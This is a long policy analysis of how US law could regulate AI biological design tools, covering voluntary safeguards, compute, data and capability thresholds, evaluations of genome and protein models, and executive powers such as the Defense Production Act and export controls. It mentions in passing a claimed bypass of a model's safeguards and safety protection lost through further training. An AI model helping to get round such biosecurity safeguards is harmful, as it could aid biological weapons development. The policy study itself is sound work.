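An earlier survey by Villalobos and Atanasov, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found safeguards in fewer than 3 percent of more than 360 models. The two surveys cover different models, so they cannot establish a trend, but neither suggests the 2024 commitments changed developers' practices much. The earlier survey did find that the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

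### The unwilling developer

Critics object that voluntary measures bind only the developers who adopt them, and that one reckless release could undo everyone else's precautions. Developers published the weights of about 23 percent of the models in Epoch AI's survey. Nobody can take those files back, and Rivera concedes that there is no effective way to monitor or control what people do with them.

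Defenders can reasonably reply that an American law would not reach developers abroad either. Of the models whose developers Epoch AI could identify, 29 percent were international collaborations, so a team that disliked American rules might be able to release its model through a partner abroad. Defenders can also argue that the few groups able to build the most powerful tools matter most, and that those groups have mostly been willing to cooperate. The commitments also call for developers to assess a model before releasing its weights, and to hold it back if they cannot resolve a serious risk.

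This reply works better for today's leading laboratories than for developers who catch up with them later. A law would at least cover developers in the United States who decline to make a voluntary commitment. Some people who have worked on voluntary safeguards also want more than such commitments. Tina Hernandez-Boussard's Stanford laboratory helped the Evo 2 team with responsible deployment. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), which she co-wrote, welcomes the community commitments as "a crucial first step" but argues for governance.

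Protein designers would rely on DNA screening to catch what a careless developer releases. Rivera agrees that screening is essential but warns against relying on it alone, because it comes late and no security measure works every time.

Rivera proposes keeping most tools open while the government works out which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them. After that, the Commerce Department could require private developers to report models that might have those abilities and submit them for testing before release. Federally funded projects would go through one review before the award and another before release. Rivera asked OSTP to write a narrow definition of the computational pathogen research that would need this review, but the July 2026 research policy does not include one.

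## Can the danger of a biological model be measured?

Rivera's plan depends on tests that the government has not yet written. Other proposals for reporting or testing duties have a similar problem, because a law has to state which models it covers. Legislators could choose models by the amount of computing used to train them, the kind of data they were trained on, or their abilities. A developer knows the computing and the data before training starts but can learn a model's abilities only by testing it, and the tests for biological design tools are still at an early stage.

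### Training compute

A compute threshold is the easiest of these rules to apply. The developer can estimate the total compute from the size of the model and the dataset, and an official can check the calculation without knowing any biology.

Compute is a poor guide to what a design tool can do. By Rivera's figures, President Biden's compute threshold would have included AlphaFold 3, which only predicts shapes, but missed RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. A threshold low enough to include RFdiffusion would also include RoseTTAFold, and therefore cover many university laboratories.

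*Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, called it an open question whether compute was a good proxy for risk in these tools. Zakaria (2026) noted in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that developers can build many of these tools with modest computing and open datasets.

Compute is more useful for comparing versions of the same model. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a GPT model that the company trained on protein data. During development, larger versions trained on more data did predictably better on protein benchmarks. A regulator could reasonably use compute to decide when a new version of a known tool deserves another look.

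### Type of training data

A rule could instead cover models that learned from the most sensitive data. The most detailed proposal is the set of five "biosecurity data levels" in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which is most of biology |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes |
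| 2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals jump between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or escape immunity and drugs |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus spread more, do more harm or escape immunity better than its natural form |

The levels were proposed as a way to control who gets the data. A legislature could also base legal requirements on them, for example by making anyone who trains a model on level 3 data report it.

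The proposal assumes that a model's abilities depend closely on its training data. There is some evidence for this, as both ESM3 and Evo 2 did poorly on viral tasks after their developers left out viral data. The higher levels consist mostly of functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a virus or a mutation does. The researchers expect a model to need these measurements because cells and bodies are so complex that a genome sequence alone may not reveal how well a virus spreads.

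*Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a blog post on a National Academies report, describes data as the leading indicator of new abilities and notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein structure. If the post is right, officials could treat a new dataset as an early warning and prepare for the models that would follow.

A trigger at level 1 would cover some plainly harmless models. Gene therapy researchers use a harmless virus to carry genes into human cells, and a model trained only on that virus's sequences would have been trained on level 1 data. The trigger would also cover ESM-2, because its developers did not filter out viral proteins. Other developers have built dozens of ordinary research models on ESM-2.

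A trigger at level 3 would spare most of these but miss others. The researchers acknowledge that several models already predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone, without functional measurements. Such a model could be quite good at a level 3 task using only level 1 data. The researchers say the scheme will need revision if models turn out to generalize this well. A rule about pathogen data would also miss the drug discovery model described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), which was repurposed within hours to propose tens of thousands of toxic molecules.

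Limits on access would mainly affect new data, since nobody can take back what public databases have already released. They could also slow the response to an outbreak, a concern that *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises about the proposed levels. The proposal would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, which seems sensible, although somebody would have to notice the outbreak and act quickly.

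### Measured capability

A rule based on a model's abilities would address the danger directly, but it needs a test and a threshold score. One well-known candidate is the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of specialist questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, while virologists answering in their own areas got 22.1 percent.

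A law covering every model that beat the specialists would have included OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Including it may have been a mistake, because the leading chatbots gave novices little measurable help in a laboratory trial that summer. The law would also have missed every protein and genome model, since these cannot answer questions in English.

An evaluator who counts refusals as wrong answers could also mistake a capable chatbot for a weak one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, found that Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused to answer 35 to 90 percent of the questions on some of its tests, but did better than a newer model on the questions they answered.

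The remedy is to test the model with its safeguards turned off. OpenAI disabled its content filters for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. An outsider can test a closed model this way only if the developer agrees or a law requires it.

### The index of biological tools

RAND Europe and a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, made the broadest attempt to rank design tools in their 2025 Global Risk Index. They found about 1,100 tools from 76 countries, in eight categories ranging from protein engineering to laboratory automation, and assessed 57 of the most advanced. Each tool's score combined its potential for misuse with its maturity and availability.

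RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they should be followed up case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

Chan and colleagues report that 61.5 percent of the tools rated dangerous (eight of 13) were fully open-source. The raters found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get. This weakens the case for voluntary safeguards, because if developers were holding back the riskier tools, they should have been harder to get.

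The raters picked the 57 tools for being advanced, so the index doesn't show that nearly a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous, though people often quote it that way. If no other tool deserved a Red rating, the Red share of all 1,100 would be just over 1 percent. Nobody knows the true share, but a rule that burdened every developer to reach the Red tools would be poorly targeted.

The index is good evidence that tools differ enough to be worth sorting, but it cannot show that a Red tool works as well as its developers report or that an Amber one is safe. Zakaria, who presented the index for RAND Europe, said its purpose is to choose which tools to assess more deeply, for example by computational testing.

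The index would also be hard to use in a law. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the index omits the names of the tools it scored. This is reasonable, because a list of the most dangerous open tools would help people who want to cause harm. But developers cannot comply with ratings they have never seen, and other scientists cannot check whether the ratings are correct.

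The ratings also become outdated quickly. Most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the researchers assessed them. RAND is now building an observatory that will continuously find and assess new tools. It will publish summaries and give trusted government users fuller assessments. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate their own model's risk, but stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate.

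### Tests of genome and protein models

Researchers have also begun to test design tools directly. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used three methods to measure what a genome model has learned about viruses.

They began with about 10.2 million sequences from viruses that infect people and measured how well the model predicted each one. The score, called perplexity, is

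perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of letters in the sequence and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct letter at position i. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random scores 4 and a model that is always certain and right scores 1. A low score means that the sequence looks familiar to the model.

They then took 156,178 mutations from 16 datasets on human viruses, whose effects other laboratories had already measured. The researchers compared the model's ranking of these mutations with the measured ranking. A score of 0 means no relation, and 1 means perfect agreement. The last test compared predictions of virulence with 369 measurements of influenza in mice.

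On the mutation test, the small version of Evo 2 scored 0.034, which is close to no relation. ESM-2, which was trained on data that included viral proteins, did clearly better. The test can therefore show a difference between two models that compute does not. The small Evo 2's training compute is close to the 10²³ threshold, so a compute rule might have covered it even though the published model could barely predict the effects of mutations in human viruses.

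These tests are cheap and repeatable, and anyone with the model's weights can run them, so an agency could plausibly require them. But they measure knowledge of existing viruses, and a model could do well on all three without being able to design a new virus that works. A model that scores well would be just as useful to a vaccine developer as to an attacker. The virulence test is the most closely related to actual harm, but it is the smallest of the three and covers only one kind of virus.

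Writing about its own protein model, OpenAI said that computer-only evaluations of such models are "often of limited value" because it is uncertain whether a better score means a more useful model. The same uncertainty applies to harmful uses, so a regulator that relies on these scores alone may be measuring something that makes little difference in a laboratory.

Studies of open models have found that the protection gained by leaving dangerous data out of training can be lost when the model is trained further. A test result therefore applies only to the version its developer published, and a testing law would have to state whether anyone who later alters the model must test it again.

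### Designs that researchers built

Making a design is the obvious way to find out whether it works. Evo and Evo 2 generated the genomes of the 16 AI-designed phages that worked in the laboratory, all based on one small natural phage. Chan and colleagues call the sequences substantially new, though they also cite work that places them in a narrow evolutionary neighborhood of known phages.

The experiment shows that a model can write an entire working genome, which no computer test could have established, but it doesn't show that a model can do the same for a virus that infects people. A dangerous human virus would have to multiply in the right cells, spread between people and evade the immune system. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which researchers had designed a new human pathogen with AI and confirmed in the laboratory that it worked. *The Age of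 AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), another blog post on the National Academies report, notes that biological models have limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease.

Researchers cannot responsibly fill this gap by building a model's most dangerous designs to see whether they work. That would be dangerous gain-of-function research, which the July 2026 policy will not fund. Evaluators have to use harmless stand-ins instead, such as phages or the safe proteins that NIST scientists redesigned for their DNA screening study.

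Testing a model on a safer stand-in for a dangerous pathogen can overstate or understate its danger. Evo 2 is good at phages, which infect bacteria, and poor at the human viruses its developers left out of its training data, so a phage test would make it look more dangerous than it was when published. A tool trained on a narrow family of human viruses might fail the same test completely and look safer than it is. Evaluators would need several stand-ins, as similar to the dangerous pathogens as safety allows, and they still could not check whether the results apply to the pathogens themselves.

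### Whether models help people do biology

Another way to measure danger is to give people a model and see what they can do with it. Early studies compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet, judging them mostly on written plans, and found little difference. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and concluded that it was immature and showed no immediate risk. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey disagreed, arguing that models could already guide a motivated user, and called for better benchmarks.

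The best laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus. The tasks used a harmless virus. A random half of the participants could use the internet and the leading chatbots of summer 2025 without their usual biological safety filters. The other half had only the internet.

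Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Because so few people finished, the result is statistically consistent with AI multiplying the success rate by anything from about a quarter to about 2.6.

The researchers therefore pooled the results of all tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group also got further, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

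AI seems to help much more with work done on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. They also report that every agent tested on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks for AI agents, beat the median human expert. In three laboratory checks, a robot assembled DNA by following an agent's instructions. If robots take over more bench work, beginners' lack of laboratory skill will offer less protection.

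These trials measure danger more directly than any benchmark does, but they have three limits as evidence for a rule on design tools. The participants were novices, while the main worry about design tools is misuse by skilled teams. The chatbots in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and newer models might help more. The trials are also slow. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, longer than the 45 days Senator Warner's bill would give the government with a model before release, and the results appeared almost six months after the work ended.

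A trial like this could still be very useful for checking faster tests. A regulator could use a benchmark if its scores reliably predicted how much a model helped people in the laboratory. The 2025 trial suggests that benchmark scores at the time did not predict this, since models that did very well on written questions made little difference to whether participants finished.

### GPT-6 and the line between two kinds of model

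On November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, without using a specialized biology model to generate the shape. Onava, a protein company, made and tested the proteins.

In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five target proteins. Binding to a target is how many drugs work, and also how many toxins and viruses begin to do harm. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), and a Japanese one, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), give the figures:

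| Task | Where tested | GPT-6 models | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design small proteins that bind a target | Laboratory | 35 of 322 bound (10.9%) | RFdiffusion, 19% in its original paper |
| Redesign the binding loops of small antibodies | Laboratory | 128 of 182 bound (70%) | None given |
| Redesign fragments of antibody drugs | Laboratory | 179 of 272 still bound (66%) | None given |
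| Build a protein around a fixed piece | Computer | 43.7% success, internal model | RFdiffusion, 27.8% |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | Computer | 18.9% success | Proteina, 17.1% |

The 10.9 and 19 percent figures come from different experiments with different sets of targets, so they can be compared only roughly. About half of GPT-6.2's successes were against a single target, and only one was against the hardest. Specialized models still supplied the amino acid sequences in that experiment and helped choose which designs to make. OpenAI also acknowledged that its models are weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence and may have memorized some benchmark answers. Binding is only a first step toward a useful protein, as OpenAI noted, or toward a harmful one.

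Even with these limits, the result undermines laws that define a biological model by its training data. GPT-6 learned mainly from text and code, so a rule for models "trained primarily on biological sequence data", like the one in Biden's order, would not cover it. GPT-4b micro is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether its original training on text counts, and a developer could choose the interpretation that suited it.

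California and European rules for general-purpose models already require OpenAI to assess biological risks. The academic developers of RFdiffusion have no such duty, even though their tool may still be better than OpenAI's models at designing proteins.

A smaller general-purpose model could fall outside both kinds of rule. Suppose that in a year or two a start-up trains a chatbot with 10²⁵ operations, mostly on text, and it designs proteins as well as GPT-6 does now. The chatbot would be below the American threshold for general models, and no rule for models trained on biology would cover it.

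The two kinds of model are also more powerful together. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested how well general-purpose models use protein design tools, and its findings suggest that these models can lower the barriers to protein design by finding the right tool and running it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, focuses on tools that contribute to biological design and engineering, "especially when used in agentic settings", meaning when an AI agent operates them. Zakaria argued that the risk changes fundamentally once a design tool is connected to a general-purpose model that can plan and reason. Testing a chatbot and a design tool separately could therefore miss dangers that arise only when they are used together.

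SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol was very good at reproducing published biological AI tools, a finding that may matter even more for regulation. Even if a developer keeps a tool's weights private, a general-purpose model may be able to rebuild the tool from the paper that describes it, in which case a rule about releasing weights would protect less than it appears to.

A law could avoid most of these definitional problems by covering any system that can, with the tools available to it, do a listed task such as designing a working protein for a chosen target. OpenAI already combines the two kinds of test to some extent. The contents of its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) list the usual questions about laboratory protocols alongside prediction tasks closer to those of a design tool. But such a law would depend entirely on good tests, since compute and data would no longer help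 determine which systems it covered.

The distinction is still useful for deciding what a developer should do once a model is covered. OpenAI can refuse a request to GPT-6, but nobody controls a downloaded copy of Evo 2. That would be true even if GPT-6 became the best model for designing proteins, so legislators may do better to base a developer's duties on how it releases a model than on what the model was trained on.

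### What would settle the matter

How accurate a threshold must be depends on the duty it triggers. A reporting rule that wrongly covers a laboratory takes up some staff time, so a crude compute or data threshold may be good enough. A testing rule that can delay a model's release needs a more accurate threshold, because a mistake could hold up a medicine or let a dangerous model through.

Dangerous tools are probably rare, which makes testing harder. Suppose that 20 of the 1,100 tools in the index were dangerous, and that a test caught 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. It would catch 18 dangerous tools, miss two and flag 54 harmless ones, so three out of four flagged tools would be harmless. A flag from such a test could justify a closer look, but not an automatic ban.

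The real error rates are unknown because no one appears to have published a study that measures them. Such a study would use a varied group of models, including general-purpose ones with access to design tools, and set the pass mark in advance. Evaluators would run the quick computer tests with safeguards off. A laboratory that did not know the scores would then build harmless designs from every model and record which ones worked. The group should include models built after the tests were written, since a regulator would have to judge those.

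If the high-scoring models produced working designs and the low-scoring ones did not, a testing duty would be workable, at least for the abilities the stand-ins represent. If the scores were only weakly related to the laboratory results, a compulsory test would take up developers' time and give the public false confidence. The evidence would then support a reporting duty at most.

In OpenAI's protein work, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the computer benchmark and also had a lower success rate in the laboratory. The two measures agree, but two models are too few to show much about whether the benchmark predicts laboratory success. OpenAI's internal model beat RFdiffusion on the same benchmark, but according to 凤凰网, that result has not yet been confirmed in the laboratory. Making the internal model's designs and testing them against the targets in RFdiffusion's original paper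 would be a cheap first check on whether the benchmark can be trusted.

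## How far can an executive order bind private developers?

The White House conceded in a footnote to its July 2026 research policy that only a new statute could stop all dangerous gain-of-function research. It added that a working group would explore "additional regulatory, legislative or other actions", including for privately funded research.

The footnote concerns laboratory experiments, not AI models, and would not bind a court. It says that existing law cannot stop all such research, which does not rule out a president stopping some of it, and it lists regulation among the options. Still, a company challenging an executive order on biological models would certainly quote it.

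How much a president can do without Congress depends on existing statutes. Several could support part of a biosecurity order, though Congress wrote none of them with biological AI models in mind.

### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman expected a national steel strike and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, 6 to 3, in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power.

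Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. If Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the action's legality depends on the circumstances.

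Congress had already addressed the seizure of private property, which weakened Truman's case. In 1947 it had considered and rejected a power to seize plants during strikes. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, let the president requisition property, but only under conditions that Truman's lawyers admitted the government had not met. Congress dropped the requisition power when it first renewed the Act in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

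Suppose a president orders every developer of a genome model to test it before release, and cites no statute. Opponents could argue that Congress has considered bills on mandatory testing and passed none, but this is weak evidence of what Congress wants, since a single senator blocked the bill that came closest to a vote. The president would still need some source of power. Truman's role as commander in chief was not enough even when he needed steel for weapons in wartime, so it is hard to see how that role could support this order in peacetime.

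A biosecurity order therefore needs a statute that authorizes it, and courts have become less willing to find new powers in old statutes. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to climate rules in 2022, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for a decision of vast economic and political significance. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

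### What section 705 allows

The Defense Production Act offers the best support for a reporting duty. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from "any person", by regulation, subpoena or otherwise, as needed to administer or enforce the Act. The president can require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer can face a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

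President Biden's 2023 order used this power to make developers report on large models, and lawyers disagreed about whether it could.

The case for the reporting duty starts with the text of section 705, which requires no emergency or shortage and leaves the president to judge what information is needed. The Commerce Department has used the section for decades to send compulsory surveys to whole industries, such as the makers of rocket engines. Commerce argued in its 2024 proposal that military suppliers would build AI models into their equipment, so the government had to know who was making the models and whether the models were reliable and secure. The Act's definition of national defense also includes homeland security and some emergency preparedness, which gives the government an argument for asking about biological weapons.

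Critics replied that an industry survey measures what companies can produce, whereas Biden wanted continuing reports on whether their products were safe, as a regulator would. They also argued that the information must help to administer the Act, and that Biden was not using the Act's other powers to get more AI models built. In their view, the reporting duty reinvented an old statute in a way that the major questions doctrine forbids.

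In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues more broadly that presidents of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidize the industries they favor. There are many recent examples. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration announced $42 million in October for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, days after promising up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia.

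These projects show that presidents can call many things national defense without being stopped. But they are poor evidence of what a court would allow against an unwilling company, because a company that receives $42 million, unlike a developer facing prosecution for withholding its test results, has no reason to sue.

No court settled the dispute while the order was in force. A court would probably have upheld the basic questions about who was training large models, how large the models were, and how developers protected the weights, because the military depends more on the industry each year. The demand for safety test results was more vulnerable to a challenge. A survey limited to biological design tools might be harder to defend than Biden's general one, because Commerce would have to explain what protein and genome models contribute to national defense. It could point to vaccines and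 to defenses against biological weapons.

Section 705 would be much weaker support for a testing duty. It lets the government demand information, but ordering developers to run new experiments to produce something to report would require a very broad reading of "report". The power to inspect property might be more useful. A president could argue that a model's weights are property and that government scientists may inspect them by testing the model themselves. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a court might well think that Congress had factories and warehouses in mind. Even if the argument succeeded, section 705 would not let officials delay a release because of the results.

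Title I of the Act is more forceful but poorly suited to the problem. It lets the president make companies put certain federal contracts ahead of their other work. The government could in theory order a safety evaluation from a developer and require the developer to do it first. Title I also lets the president control how scarce materials are distributed, but a file that anyone can copy is not scarce.

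### The Act expires on December 11, 2026

As of December 5, 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force, but its main powers are due to end on December 11. The stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on September 2 moved that date from September 30, in an amendment printed in the Congressional Record. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the whole law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48.

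Congress will probably extend the Act again, because it has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. But the Act sometimes lapses, most recently in October and November 2025.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions that never expire, and section 705 is not one of them. A lapse might not end the information power immediately, because section 705 authorizes the president to use it while the Act is in effect and for two years afterward. However, the clause that sets the expiration date does not provide for those two extra years. A company that received a demand during a lapse would have a decent argument for ignoring it, but would risk prosecution.

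A House bill, H.R. 7688, would keep the Act in force until September 30, 2031. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) found no companion bill in the Senate as of August. The bill would limit the Title I power over contracts to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It would also expand the definition of national defense to emphasize public health events, which would make a survey of biological models easier to justify.

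### Export controls and the letter to Anthropic

Export control law is more powerful than the Defense Production Act in one respect, because officials can use it to block a transaction. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government require a license before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export.

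In June 2026 the administration used this law to take two AI models off the market. Ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a voluntary framework, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing a license requirement on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause their release, without success. Officials had become alarmed after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards.

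The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. By the end of the month, Commerce had authorized release to specific trusted partners.

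Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. S&P Global reported that Undersecretary Kessler, who heads the export bureau, said such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Commerce can therefore act within hours, but with fewer people to catch a mistake.

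Whether the letter was lawful is unclear. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. The main difficulty is whether access to a model counts as an export, the question in the title of Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* When a person in Paris sends a prompt to a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only the answer crosses the border. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the letter as an unprecedented extension of technology-transfer laws to the mere use of a model.

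Commerce advised cloud companies in 2009 that letting customers use their computers was not an export, and Anthropic could have cited that advice. The House also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already clearly cover it. But the 2018 act defines exports broadly, and judges seldom question the government's national security judgments. Congress also exempted export control decisions from the usual statute for challenging agencies in court, so a company would mostly have to argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its authority under the act.

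Commerce could send a similar letter to the developer of a biological model, and might have a stronger legal basis for doing so. Its rules already let it require a license for an item that poses an unacceptable risk of being used to make biological weapons anywhere in the world. Export controls could also apply to the model's output. A chatbot's answers are usually harmless text, but instructions for making a listed pathogen can be controlled technology, so sending them abroad through a model might count as an export even if the model's weights stayed in the United States.

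### Why published models escape

The exemption for published software in Commerce's export rules covers Evo 2 and other open models. Commerce's first general rule on model weights, issued in January 2025, also excluded published weights. It would have required licenses to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

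A president could try to act before a developer posts its model weights by having the Commerce Department notify the developer in writing that it needs a license first. Officials would have to learn of the planned release in time, perhaps from a report under the Defense Production Act. Together, the two statutes could work somewhat like a licensing system.

But a second exemption covers the results of fundamental research, which is research that scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. It applies to results researchers intend to publish, so it can protect a model before its release. The Arc Institute would have a strong claim to the exemption, stronger than that of a start-up that had kept its methods secret until the week of the release.

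Commerce could rewrite both exemptions because they are in its own regulations. It has already made exceptions for some encryption software and for files for printing guns. It could conceivably make another for genome models trained on the most dangerous viral data, but a developer would challenge it as a restriction on speech.

### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 looks more promising for a president who wants to act quickly. After declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

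Trump used the act in 2025 to impose tariffs on most of the world. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that he could not. The Court rejected the government's argument that a power to "regulate" imports included a power to tax them. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine.

The ruling left the act's traditional uses intact. A president can still freeze a foreign company's assets or forbid Americans to do business with it, so an order could bar developers from selling access to a biological model to named Chinese institutions. The act also lets a president demand information about the transactions it covers. Biden used that power when he told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models, and the department proposed a rule in January 2024. A similar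 rule for biological models could help the government notice a foreign team training one on American computers.

A testing duty for domestic developers is harder to justify. If a Boston company trains a model with American investors' money and sells access to American laboratories, there may be no foreign interest for the president to regulate. The tariff ruling also makes it riskier to argue that a general word such as "regulate" authorizes a system of premarket testing.

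The act also bars the president from using it to restrict trade in "information or informational materials", in any format, apart from some that are already under export control. In 2020, federal judges relied on this limit when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights count as informational material, but the developer of an open model would have a good argument that they do.

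Public health law is an even less likely source of authority. The health department can make regulations to stop communicable diseases from spreading between states, and in 2021 it tried to use this power to halt evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Supreme Court rejected the attempt, pointing to the measures the statute lists, such as fumigation and the destruction of infected articles. Restricting a model that might someday help someone make a pathogen is further from those examples than halting evictions was.

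### The government as a customer

A president can also set terms for companies that sell to the government. The Procurement Act of 1949 lets the president issue directives that he or she considers necessary to make federal purchasing economical and efficient. Presidents have used it to impose rules on contractors about discrimination, wages and much else.

Biden went further in September 2021 and required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Three federal appeals courts ruled against the mandate, mainly on the grounds that it regulated the health of millions of workers and had too little to do with how the government buys things. A fourth upheld it, but that decision lost its force when Biden ended the mandate in 2023 and the case became moot. The Supreme Court never decided the question, so the older test still matters in some courts. It requires a close enough connection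 between the rule and economy or efficiency in purchasing.

An order requiring the government to buy only AI models whose developers have evaluated them for biological misuse would probably pass that test, because it concerns the product the government is buying. Trump set similar terms in July 2025, when he ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet the order's standards of political neutrality.

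Requiring a contractor to test every model it makes, including those it sells only to private customers, would be legally riskier. The government could argue that it needs trustworthy suppliers, but that argument resembles the one that failed for the contractor vaccine mandate. The contractor would reply that an agency buying a chatbot for office work gains nothing from a test of an unrelated protein model.

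Purchasing terms would influence Microsoft or Google far more than a small developer of design tools, because a start-up that sells its model to drug companies can decline federal business. Developers can likewise avoid grant terms by declining federal grants, although these terms reach many universities that sell nothing to the government.

### Is publishing a model a form of speech?

Even if a statute authorized it, an order that stopped a developer from publishing would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. The leading cases come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software much like a weapon.

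Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code (the version that programmers read and edit). The government said he needed an export license. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein, 2 to 1. It held that source code can express ideas, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion to block publication. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

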